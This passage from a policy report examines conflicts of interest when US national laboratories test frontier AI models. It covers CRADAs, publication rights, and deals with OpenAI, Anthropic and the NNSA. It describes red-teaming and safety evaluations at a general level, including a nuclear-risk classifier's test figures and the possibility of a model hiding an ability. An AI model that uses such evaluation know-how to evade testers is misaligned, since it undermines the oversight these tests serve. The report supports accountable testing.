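The ban also removes a reason to be unfairly harsh. If Microsoft tested Google's newest model for the government, a bad result might win Microsoft some customers, and Google would have an obvious reason to dispute it. A laboratory that doesn't sell chatbots gains no customers when Google's model fails, so its negative findings are easier to believe.

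The ban on competing with industry mainly protects the developer. The public is more likely to suffer from a test that is too lenient, and the ban does not reduce a center's incentive to be lenient. A center may want early access to the developer's next model, or a research partnership that will help it recruit scientists, and a good result would help it get both.

Competitors can make useful testers because they have a strong motive to look for faults. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Relying entirely on such exchanges would be risky for a government safety program, since two rivals can agree to go easy on each other. But a tester that doesn't compete with the developer can still have very little desire to find a problem.

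### When the developer is a partner or supplier

A laboratory can depend heavily on an AI company without competing with anyone. For example, its fusion researchers might use a developer's model every day under a joint research agreement that gives them early versions and help from the company's engineers. The laboratory's security team might then have to test the next version. If the team found a serious danger and the developer delayed the release, the fusion researchers would have to wait too.

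The laboratory in this example has complied with the no-compete rule because it hasn't bid for anything. The Energy Department's competition test wouldn't help either. The department's order on federal projects excludes CRADAs, and its order on non-federal projects covers work that a customer pays a laboratory to do. Even where the test applies, an official could truthfully certify that a project takes no business from American companies while the developer paying for it becomes one of the laboratory's most valued customers.

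The ban may slightly increase this dependence, because a laboratory that can't sell AI has to get its most capable models from companies that can. Limiting what a tester may receive from the company it is testing would do more to make testers independent of developers, but the no-compete rule contains no such limit.

### Do laboratories' own AI models make them competitors?

Some laboratories build AI models themselves. Argonne National Laboratory, an FFRDC near Chicago, has developed AuroraGPT, a family of language models for scientific research. The November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission called for more scientific models, trained on government data.

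An Energy Department laboratory doesn't break the no-compete rule when it builds a model with the department's funding, because it isn't bidding against a company. The department's competition test doesn't apply either, since it covers only outside work that the department's budget doesn't directly fund.

The overhauled FAR's outright ban on using privileged access to compete with the private sector might give a developer a better argument. Suppose Argonne trained a model on data that no company could obtain, then gave the model away to universities that had been paying for Claude. Anthropic could call that competition. Argonne could answer that laboratories normally share research software, and the regulation doesn't define competing in a way that would settle the dispute. A separate provision forbids quantity production or manufacturing at an FFRDC unless legislation authorizes it. Its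 drafters were presumably thinking of hardware, and it's unclear whether running a chatbot for a million users would count.

Argonne's AuroraGPT seems to compete little with commercial models so far. Its early versions were meant for scientists and had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the largest commercial models. If Argonne found that a commercial chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent, the finding would not win AuroraGPT customers.

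A test of scientific ability would be different. Suppose the Energy Department had to choose between funding AuroraGPT for another year and buying licenses from a developer. Argonne's scientists should not compare the two, because they would be judging their own work and their jobs might depend on the answer. That is a clear case of impaired objectivity, even though the no-compete rule allows Argonne to build the model. The department could ask another laboratory, but so many are involved in the Genesis Mission that the department might struggle to find one with no stake.

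Building models also helps a laboratory test them. People who have trained a model know how a company can tune one to do well on a particular test, so they are harder to fool. A laboratory with a usable model of its own could also fall back on it if a developer withdrew access. AuroraGPT therefore seems a smaller threat to neutral safety testing than a laboratory's reliance on commercial models.

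### Industry complaints and private AI evaluators

Companies that sell services to the government have complained about FFRDCs for decades, often through their trade association, the Professional Services Council. They argue that the centers drift from specialized research into routine engineering and management support that companies could do, and that agencies like using the centers because agencies can assign them work without a competition. Congress has responded to these complaints by limiting how much work the Defense Department may buy from its centers. In 1996 MITRE moved its non-FFRDC work into a separate organization, Mitretek Systems, now Noblis.

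Defenders of the centers reply that a company advising the government may later want to sell it a product, so it shouldn't see its rivals' secrets. They add that a center builds up decades of knowledge, which an agency would lose if it changed contractors every few years. Both replies are stronger for difficult technical judgments than for routine support.

Price also causes friction. The Energy Department's policy is to recover the full cost of outside work. But according to its order on non-federal projects, the law caps the administrative charge at 3 percent of the work's cost, and that charge includes any depreciation and interest. A private evaluator has to pay for its own computers and may reasonably feel that it is competing with a subsidized laboratory.

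AI testing could easily revive these disputes. Private organizations now do some of the work a laboratory might do. METR, a California nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete, and Scale AI builds benchmarks with CAISI. If CAISI paid Los Alamos to measure a new model's hacking skills, a private evaluator could argue that the FAR does not allow the laboratory to do this work for an outside agency because the private sector already offers it, and that the Energy Department should refuse to certify the project.

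This argument would be much weaker if the test required secret knowledge of nuclear weapons. It would also be weaker if the Energy Department itself requested the test, because the restrictions on outside work don't apply to a sponsor's own tasks. The department's test for competition protects only the domestic private sector, so a British evaluator couldn't rely on it.

An evaluator that felt pushed out could complain to the laboratory's technology partnership ombudsman. Every laboratory operator must appoint one to hear outside organizations' complaints about its partnerships. But the operator chooses the ombudsman, who can only help to resolve complaints. The National Nuclear Security Administration also has an office that both helps to set policy on work for other federal agencies and advocates for that work across its sites. A company that thinks the laboratories already do too much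 of this work may not find that office reassuring.

If private evaluators won the argument, testing might not become more independent. The FAR's criterion is whether work is "otherwise available from the private sector", and the private alternative doesn't have to be neutral. Some private evaluators take money or computing credits from developers, and Meta owns nearly half of Scale. An agency could reasonably decide that a test is not truly available from a company with a stake in the result, but the no-compete rule does not require it to.

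## Which agreements let a national laboratory work with an AI company, and who controls the results?

Under the no-compete rule, a national laboratory can still work with an AI company in several ways. The two can sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU) or do joint research under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), or the company can pay the laboratory to do work for it. The laboratory can also buy the company's product or test it for another federal agency. The terms on money, secrecy and publication differ for each arrangement, and they matter most when a test goes badly for the developer.

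### Memorandums of understanding

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no enforceable duties, so neither side has to pay for anything and either can withdraw. It typically leaves inventions, data and publication to later contracts. If the developer wants to show the laboratory something confidential before then, the two normally sign a separate nondisclosure agreement.

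Memorandums of understanding (MOUs) are quick to sign and easy to announce. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies with MOUs for the Genesis Mission. Some of the 24 organizations already had projects with the department, and others had only expressed interest. Radical AI, which had no project, negotiated changes to its MOU to suit its robotic laboratory, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Companies on the list may therefore have agreed to different terms.

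An ordinary memorandum of understanding (MOU) gives a developer no legal control over a test result, but it might still make a laboratory director reluctant to embarrass a company after just celebrating their partnership in public.

### How a CRADA works

Congress authorized cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for federally run laboratories in 1986 and extended them to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code governs these agreements.

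Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the company may contribute money, staff, equipment, services or intellectual property, and the laboratory may contribute any of these except money. For example, the laboratory could give a developer's engineers a month on a supercomputer, but it couldn't pay their salaries. The work must be specific research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. A CRADA can't take the place of a procurement contract.

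A laboratory can't pay the company under a CRADA, but the company can pay some or all of the laboratory's costs, because the law lets the laboratory do its share "with or without reimbursement". In comments on the Energy Department's model agreements, IBM's *Exhibit A* distinguished a CRADA from hired work by whether the company "hires" the laboratory's staff or collaborates with them. By that standard, a developer could pay for an entire test and still call it a CRADA, as long as its own engineers took a real part in the research.

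A contractor-run laboratory must send its agency the proposed agreement and a joint work statement, which describes the project's purpose and scope and each party's responsibilities. The agency has 30 days to approve, request changes to or reject the documents, and it must explain any rejection or requested change in writing. The laboratory can't sign the agreement until the agency has approved both documents, but the law lets the agency waive this procedure.

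The Department of Energy has made approval easier for routine projects. Its order *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, dated August 5, 2026, lets an operator approve a CRADA itself if the project falls within a master scope of work, a kind of advance approval that also exists for strategic partnership projects. The operator must explain to the contracting officer in writing why the project fits, and must regularly report the agreements it has approved.

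This shortcut is for projects with low statutory, financial and national security risk and little risk to human or animal subjects. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon would probably need federal review, while a joint project to speed up fusion simulations might not. The order's list of risks to consider does not include the possibility that the laboratory will later have to judge its partner's product.

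A new order binds an operator only after the department writes it into that operator's contract. The contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, lists the new order with the date August 18, 2026. A laboratory whose contract hasn't changed still works under the previous order.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), each partner normally owns what its own employees invent. The company also gets an option on an exclusive license to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement, within a field of use that the partners agree on in advance. The government keeps a free license to use those inventions itself.

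Suppose a laboratory scientist working with a developer patents a way to detect when a model is hiding an ability. The developer could take an exclusive license for commercial AI testing and sue a private evaluator that used the method without permission. Any royalties would go partly to the scientist and partly to the laboratory's research. The laboratory would be earning money from a company it might have to test, which is a clear case of impaired objectivity.

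### What the partners may keep secret

The secrecy rules treat information a company brings to a CRADA differently from information the project produces. The law forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information that the laboratory gets from the company. For an unreleased model, this would normally cover the weights (the model's parameters) and the training methods.

Results are easier to release. The law allows but does not require the government to protect them for up to five years, and only if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had the company supplied them. The protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records.

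In 2021, Congress allowed agencies to protect information for up to 30 years if it could reasonably need that long to be commercialized. The law mentions nuclear technology, where a reactor design might take decades to become a product. Under the Energy Department's current order, the operator and the company may request the longer period in writing. The contracting officer and the department's patent lawyers must agree that the request justifies it.

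These rules suit a battery company, which won't pay for research if its competitors can read the results the next day. They fit safety findings poorly, because nobody is going to sell, for example, the discovery that a model gives good instructions for poisoning a reservoir.

The developer could still argue that the finding is confidential business information because releasing it would reveal how the model's safeguards work and hurt sales. That argument has some support in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which the Supreme Court decided that business information can be confidential under FOIA without proof that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. A request for 30 years of protection would be much harder to defend, because a dangerous flaw isn't a technology that the developer needs time to bring to market.

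### Who may publish the results of a CRADA

The Energy Department keeps its standard CRADA in a guide separate from the order. An operator with delegated authority may change much of the standard wording but not the clauses the department has double-underlined.

An older standard version, the Department of Energy's *Stevenson-Wydler (15 USC 3710a) Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2019), required each partner to let the other review a publication in advance. The reviewing partner had 30 days to send written objections "to be considered by the publishing Party". Under those terms, a developer could object to the laboratory's paper but not veto it.

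The developer has more power over confidential material. Under the 2019 terms, each partner could mark qualifying results from its own employees as protected, but it needed the other partner's agreement to mark results from that partner's employees. A developer could therefore protect its own engineers' analysis of why the model failed, which might be the most useful part of the project, but it couldn't suppress the laboratory's measurements without the laboratory's agreement.

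The 2019 wording could also lead to a dispute about the model's answers. When a laboratory chemist types a question and the developer's model generates an answer, it isn't obvious whose employees produced it. The partners would be wise to settle this in the statement of work. A laboratory that hopes to test the developer's next model might agree to whatever markings the developer wants.

Marking a result as protected delays access for the public and the developer's competitors, but not for the government. Federal employees could see protected information without signing a nondisclosure agreement, because the Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for them to leak it. The department could also have it sent to its other laboratories for government use.

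The public should at least be able to learn that the project exists. The 2019 agreement required an abstract suitable for public release at the start and a final report at the end. Both went to the Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which manages the Department of Energy's research publications. The current order requires a final technical report even if the partners end the project early, though the report may carry markings that restrict who can read it. The department's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) sets the general aim of making research results public "in a timely manner", within legal, security and privacy limits.

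Either partner could end the 2019 agreement on 60 days' notice. A developer that disliked the early results could therefore leave, but the laboratory would keep the results it already had and still owe the department a report.

For small projects, the Department of Energy has used a shorter form, the *Stevenson-Wydler (15 USC 3710a) Short-Form Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2016). According to its instructions, most changes need the contracting officer's approval and will probably delay the start. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to accept the standard terms, which may help a laboratory protect its right to publish.

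### Conflicts of interest in the CRADA law

The CRADA law's conflict-of-interest provisions mainly concern individuals. An agency that allows CRADAs must make sure, by reviewing its standards of conduct for employees, that they cover the conflicts these agreements are likely to create. The law's examples involve current or former employees, or their partners, who negotiate licenses or CRADAs with a federal agency. If an agency can't resolve such conflicts under existing law, it must propose a change to Congress.

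The drafters were evidently thinking of a scientist who invents something at a laboratory and later negotiates for the rights on behalf of a start-up. The law doesn't stop a laboratory from testing the product of a company that funds its research.

A standard technology-transfer clause in the laboratories' contracts requires operators to have procedures for avoiding organizational as well as personal conflicts of interest. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) restricts employees who have a financial interest in an outside organization that has a substantial stake in a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or company-funded project. The Energy Department's contracting officer can approve exceptions in advance.

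The Berkeley policy doesn't count an employee's interest in the University of California itself, which is understandable, since the university pays everyone's salary. So the policy wouldn't cover a case where the university had a large research contract with the AI company whose model the laboratory was testing. The sponsor would have to handle that case under the organizational rules.

### NIST can use the same law

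The CRADA law's definition of a laboratory includes facilities where federal employees do research as well as FFRDCs, so the law covers NIST and therefore CAISI. NIST cited the same section of the U.S. Code as part of its authority in a 2026 agreement for companies and other organizations joining a research consortium. Scale AI's agreement with CAISI is also a CRADA.

The terms can also be very similar. The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), the only federally managed national laboratory, published a model agreement in February 2026. NETL's *Short Form CRADA* (2026) allows up to five years of protection for results and lets each side mark what its own employees produce, as the 2019 agreement did. Either side can leave with 30 days' notice. The model's main text doesn't give a partner time to review publications, so a developer has less influence on that point than under the 2019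 agreement.

The NETL form gives the developer some control over publicity. Neither side may use the other's name in promotional activity, including press releases about the agreement, without written approval. A technical report is not promotion, but the developer might argue that the laboratory needs permission to issue a press release headed with the developer's name and a bad test score.

A contractor-run laboratory such as Los Alamos needs its agency's consent before it signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), unless the agency has waived this requirement. The director of a federally run laboratory such as NIST may sign with the agency's general permission, though the agency head can reserve 30 days to object. The formal rules therefore give a CRADA at Los Alamos more outside scrutiny than one at NIST.

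Federally run laboratories may also use a partner company's money to hire people for a project without counting them against the agency's staff limits. An institute with a small budget and a hiring freeze could find this very attractive. The arrangement could also make a laboratory more dependent on the company, because the new testers would work for the government but keep their jobs only as long as the company kept paying.

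Signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) doesn't make a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) more or less independent than a government-run institute that signs the same agreement. Independence depends more on what the partner contributes, how the results are marked, and what other business the two have together than on the laboratory's legal category.

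### Bridge agreements under the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has adapted the CRADA for one large Genesis Mission funding call, which offers federal money to companies. The department can't pay a company through a CRADA, so it uses two documents. It pays the company through a funding agreement, made under a separate legal authority, when the company reaches agreed milestones. A "bridge agreement" based on the CRADA law sets the terms between the company and the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) lists templates for both.

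A developer can thus receive federal money for a project it shares with a laboratory, even though none of that money passes through the bridge agreement. Under the ordinary CRADA order, a company may also count funds from an earlier federal award as its own contribution if the terms of that award allow it.

For testing, the most important terms concern who owns the tests. A clause for this funding call in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) defines "AI artifacts" to include evaluation suites, model weights, prompts and outputs. For proprietary projects, the partners must agree on the rights to these artifacts before work begins. If a laboratory improves its own benchmark during such a project, the developer could gain rights to it, so the laboratory should keep any benchmark it plans to use for independent testing out of the project.

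Open projects encourage publication, but in proprietary projects the organization receiving the award may protect certain data, usually for up to five years. During that time, outsiders generally need the organization's written permission to see the data.

The funding call has stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the CRADA law. Under the sample funding agreement, the recipient must have a policy that covers organizational conflicts, disclose any actual or potential conflict as soon as reasonably practical, and work out a mitigation plan with the department. An AI developer that receives funding must meet these requirements, but only for work under this call. They would not cover a separate safety test of the same company's model.

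### Strategic partnership projects for companies

In a strategic partnership project, the company is a customer and normally pays the full cost. The project is subject to the competition test and approvals described earlier.

The Department of Energy's order on these projects leaves publication rights to the individual agreement. It allows the parties to protect information "for a period" but sets no maximum. Unlike the CRADA order, it doesn't explicitly require a final technical report to the department's publications office. The department's lawyers decide whether to waive the government's patent rights.

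Standard agreements have usually let a customer that pays the full cost own the inventions and mark the resulting data as its own. Once the customer has marked the data, the laboratory needs the customer's permission to publish it. Either side can usually end the work on written notice.

Letting the company control the results is reasonable when a manufacturer wants to know how its new alloy behaves under radiation, because the public hasn't paid for the answer and may have no interest in it. It is a poor arrangement for testing whether a chatbot helps terrorists, because the developer can publish a reassuring result and withhold an alarming one. A laboratory could insist on the right to publish, and a contracting officer could refuse to approve the project without it, but the order requires neither.

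The operator doesn't normally make a profit on these projects. The Energy Department also has a less common type of contract, the agreement for commercializing technology, that lets the operator charge extra for taking on risks the government would otherwise bear. Testing under this agreement would give the operator a direct reason to want the developer's repeat business.

### Buying a company's product

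A laboratory can also buy access to a model like any other customer. The operator pays for a license or subscription with money from its federal contract, under purchasing rules that the Energy Department oversees. The developer still owns the model, and the license determines what the laboratory may do with the outputs, within the limits of federal purchasing rules.

A laboratory that tests the public version of a model doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It can run tests whenever it likes, and the developer normally has no right to see a draft of the results. But the laboratory gets the model only after its release and can't see how it behaves with its safeguards removed.

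The license can also restrict publication. For decades, some database companies have barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. A laboratory that plans to publish should check the license for a similar clause before it buys.

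A developer's terms of use usually forbid asking for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the developer can generally suspend customers who break those terms. A laboratory may therefore need the developer's written permission to ask the most important questions, which gives the developer some control over the test.

### Tests for another federal agency

A laboratory can test a model for an agency other than the Energy Department, such as CAISI or the Department of Homeland Security, and that agency pays the full cost. Under the Energy Department's order on federal projects, the price may include a contribution to the laboratory's own discretionary research, so the laboratory can gain a little from a project. If the test counts as intelligence work, the Energy Department's intelligence office must also approve it.

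An interagency agreement sets the scope, funding and other terms of the test. The agency that ordered the test normally receives the report and decides whether to release it, subject to classification rules and the laws on confidential business information. Under its main contract, the laboratory's operator can usually claim title to its employees' inventions, and the government receives a license.

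The interagency agreement is attractive mainly because the developer is not a party to it and so cannot review drafts or withhold payment. But if the model is unreleased, the developer still has to agree to supply it. The developer can attach conditions, which the agency may have to pass on to the laboratory.

The Energy Department can also order a test and pay for it from its own budget, as it does with other research. No interagency paperwork is then needed, and the report goes to the department instead of an outside agency.

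### One $2 million test, arranged three ways

Suppose a developer is about to release a new AI model. Idaho National Laboratory, which studies attacks on power grids, will test whether the model could help someone take over the equipment in an electrical substation. The test will cost $2 million in staff time, hardware and computing, whichever agreement the parties use.

| | CRADA | Strategic partnership project | Work for a federal agency |
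|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer and the Energy Department share the cost, or the developer pays it all | The developer | The agency that orders the test |
| Who approves | The Energy Department, or the operator under a master scope | The Energy Department, or the operator under a master scope | The ordering agency and the Energy Department, or the operator under a master scope |
| Who owns inventions | Each partner owns its own, and the developer has a license option | Usually the developer | Usually the laboratory's operator |
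| How long results may stay secret | Up to 5 years, or 30 with special approval | As long as the agreement provides | Depends on the agency, the law and its promises to the developer |
| Who may publish | The laboratory, typically after a 30-day review and without protected material | Usually the developer | Usually the ordering agency |
| Who can end it | Either partner, on notice | Usually either side, on notice | The ordering agency, though the developer can withdraw the model |

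Three weeks before the planned release, the laboratory's team finds that the model wrote a working attack in 18 of 60 attempts with its safeguards on.

Suppose that under the CRADA, the Energy Department contributes $1.2 million and the developer contributes $500,000 in cash and $300,000 worth of its engineers' time. Those engineers work alongside the laboratory's staff, so the developer hears the news the same day. The laboratory can also tell the Energy Department right away. If the agreement follows the 2019 terms, the laboratory must send the developer a draft and allow 30 days for objections before publishing.

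The developer could therefore release the model before the review period ends. It might reasonably object that the paper would teach people how to attack a substation, and the laboratory might cut the technical details in response. The laboratory might also need written permission to publish any description of how the safeguards worked. It could still publish the figure of 18 in 60, unless it had agreed to mark that figure as protected. The public would still learn something about the finding, though probably late.

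In the strategic partnership project, the laboratory sends the report to the developer, its customer. A responsible company would delay the release and repair the model, but a less responsible one could ignore the report, and under the usual terms the laboratory couldn't publish it. The contracting officer would know about the project but might not receive the result. A scientist who thought the danger was urgent would probably have to ask the laboratory's lawyers which federal officials she was allowed to tell.

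If CAISSI orders and pays for the test, the laboratory becomes less dependent on the developer but more dependent on the administration. The laboratory reports the finding to CAISSI, and the developer can't suppress the report because it isn't the customer. CAISSI can warn other agencies and press the developer to fix the model before release. It can also decide not to publish, and the laboratory would normally have to accept that. If senior officials didn't want to embarrass an important American company, the finding might never be released outside the government.

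Classification could override the publication terms in all three cases. If the model had produced secret information about nuclear weapons instead of an attack on a substation, neither the laboratory nor the developer could have published the details without the government's permission.

Laboratories can also have more than one of these agreements with the same company. Idaho might test the developer's model for CAISSI while its reactor engineers work with the developer under a CRADA. Before the laboratory accepts CAISSI's money, an Energy Department official must certify that the test fits the laboratory's mission, won't harm the department's own programs, won't compete with private companies and won't burden the department later. The official doesn't have to certify that the laboratory has no other business with the company whose model it will test.

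## What business do the research centers already do with frontier developers?

Several national laboratories have tested AI models from companies they also do business with. Los Alamos has studied whether ChatGPT could help an amateur do laboratory biology, and it runs an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, gives its whole staff access to Claude, which the laboratory's sponsor, the NNSA, tests for nuclear risks. The companies and laboratories announce these deals freely but rarely publish the contracts, so most public information comes from press releases, which usually omit the price and the terms on who may publish unfavorable results.

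### The Genesis Mission memorandums and what followed

The Energy Department announced its 24 Genesis Mission memorandums on December 18, 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with a path to follow-on agreements once specific projects take shape. Anthropic called its arrangement a "multi-year partnership" that could affect work at all 17 laboratories, but most of its wording was about the future: the company "seeks to" provide Claude and a team of engineers, and "aspires to" expand its existing work with the department. Google DeepMind went a little further that month and offered scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses.

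At this stage the laboratories were prospective research partners. The announcements from the department, OpenAI and Anthropic included neither sums of money nor the text of a memorandum.

In February 2026 the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, which helps companies, universities and laboratories find partners and respond to funding calls together. RTI International, a research nonprofit, administers it through an intermediary called TechWerx. The department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists a planned working group on "AI model development and validation". Validation here probably means checking whether a scientific model gives correct answers, which is different from safety testing. But the same few laboratory experts could easily end up doing both, and the developers would be their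 colleagues in the working group.

Companies pledged $2.4 billion to the consortium in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The article gave no figures for Anthropic or Google. Companies set the prices of their own computing credits, so OpenAI's contribution may cost it much less than $200 million.

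The clearest binding commitments are federal grants. A $293 million Department of Energy funding call required large teams to have a private-sector partner in order to apply, and encouraged small teams to find one. The partner didn't have to be an AI developer, and for a fusion project it might be a reactor company. The department had chosen 297 projects by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

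Energy Secretary Chris Wright has described the department's approach to partnerships as skipping the long process to "make a business deal that works for industry and government." GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) gives an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which leases a supercomputer from the chipmaker AMD and supplies the building, power and cooling. Speed is useful when chips go out of date in a few years, but the long process includes a conflict-of-interest review that still has to be done.

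Contracts between laboratories and frontier developers are hard to trace to the December memorandums, and the best-documented deals predate them.

### OpenAI at Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint biology study of how much a model could help experts and novices with physical laboratory work, where knowing the instructions isn't enough. OpenAI (2024) said the tests would include a voice system it hadn't yet released and would follow its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The laboratory was therefore both a tester and a research partner from the start, and it worked partly from OpenAI's idea of what to measure.

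Six months later Los Alamos began using OpenAI's technology on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, with help from Microsoft. By August 2025 Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

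OpenAI also said that its support for nuclear security work would involve "careful and selective review of use cases", and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. It didn't say whether it could refuse a use. Neither side disclosed the price or the type of contract, so it isn't clear whether the laboratory pays.

Romero-Severson and three Los Alamos colleagues, including Harvey, published the biology results in December 2025 in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten laboratory employees to insert a gene into *E. coli* bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, a harmless protein. None of the ten had experience with this kind of work. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet.

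Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all the steps on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had completed them. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group. Ten people are far too few to show that the model helped, as the paper acknowledges. The staff also gave hints to participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

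Since 2024, the study had dropped the experts, voice and video. In early trials, the multimodal version of ChatGPT often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The final version of the study used text, and participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. The partnership didn't stop Romero-Severson and colleagues from publishing the product's faults, though these faults made the model look less dangerous. The paper came out a year after OpenAI launched o1, too late to affect the decision to release it.

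The laboratory's discretionary research program funded the study. OpenAI provided the models, and the paper acknowledges technical help from two OpenAI employees. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes the same division of labor, with the laboratory contributing the experimental design. This arrangement is better than having the developer pay for its own test.

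The paper's conflict-of-interest statement mentions the free access and declares no other financial, personal or professional conflicts. It doesn't mention the Venado supercomputer deal. This is normal in scientific publishing, because such statements cover the authors' own interests and none of them personally gained from the deal. But one coauthor belonged to the laboratory's National Security AI Office, whose director had welcomed OpenAI's models when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the deal. Nothing in the paper suggests that these connections changed the results, but readers can't judge the laboratory's interest in OpenAI from the statement.

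### Anthropic's nuclear work with the NNSA

The NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA specialists working in a top-secret environment red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they deliberately tried to get dangerous answers out of it. After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a safeguard together.

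According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The company then generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from NNSA examples and ran the classifier on them, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.

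The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful. Real conversations about building nuclear weapons are very rare, so false alarms matter much more in use than in the test. When Anthropic tried the classifier on real traffic, it flagged some conversations in which people were asking about nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East. A further review step cleared these false alarms.

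These figures describe the safeguard. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published detailed results of the red-teaming, which would be better evidence of how dangerous Claude itself was. Some of those results are surely classified. The legal form of the collaboration and any payments are also undisclosed.

The NNSA and the laboratories began as testers and, after the first year, became research partners as well. If the NNSA now asked a laboratory that had worked on the classifier to assess Claude's safety, the laboratory would be judging its own work along with Anthropic's.

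### Commercial models for laboratory staff

Livermore is an ordinary customer by comparison. In July 2025 it extended Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, to about 10,000 scientists and other staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists uses ranging from fusion research to predicting how a radioactive release would spread, but does not give a price.

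Other laboratories have smaller arrangements. Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest were testing Claude as a coding assistant in mid-2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. The department's suite of AI tools offered Claude and Google's Gemini, and its technology office was adding OpenAI. The office had no plans to add xAI's Grok because few employees had asked for it, though xAI had signed one of the December memorandums.

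Laboratory staff also help the developers improve their products. OpenAI and the laboratories held an event at nine sites where more than 1,000 scientists tried AI models on problems from their own fields. OpenAI said that the scientists' structured feedback would inform its future systems. A company would normally have to pay a lot for feedback from that many scientists. They were testers in a sense, but they tested whether the models were useful, and a developer has good reason to welcome that kind of criticism.

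### MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute and RAND

The FFRDCs that mainly do studies and analysis have fewer public deals of this size. MITRE worked as a research partner with Microsoft and other companies on a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, now called ATLAS. It is also an Nvidia customer and has built a computing facility for federal agencies around an Nvidia supercomputer.

The Software Engineering Institute's work is closer to model testing. In early 2024, its researchers and OpenAI employees jointly published advice on evaluating a language model's cybersecurity skills. They argued that exam-style questions reveal little and that evaluators should use realistic tasks. The advice is sensible, and OpenAI's staff knew things about the models that outsiders didn't. But if an agency based a test on that advice and used it on OpenAI's models, the company would have helped shape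 its own evaluation.

The dispute over RAND was about a donor, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. RAND, a nonprofit that runs four FFRDCs for defense and homeland security agencies, received more than $15 million from it in 2023 for work on AI and biological risks. That December, Politico reported the grants and RAND's part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

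Critics pointed out that the donor, Open Philanthropy, had links with Anthropic. Its main funder, the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in the company, and one of Open Philanthropy's founders was married to Anthropic's president. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped with the order. It said that this was part of its mission to advise the government and that its own policies protected its research from funders' influence.

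The grants are weak evidence of bias toward Anthropic. They came from a foundation whose stated worry was that AI might be very dangerous, and that worry could just as easily make a researcher too harsh. Matheny's trusteeship was a more direct problem. He gave it up in December 2023, according to Anthropic to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. The Defense Department's restriction on shared board seats might well not have covered the trusteeship, because the trust isn't the company's board.

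A donor can also support RAND without paying any of its FFRDCs, so the gap in the disclosure rules for parent organizations matters here too.

### What happened when the government banned Claude

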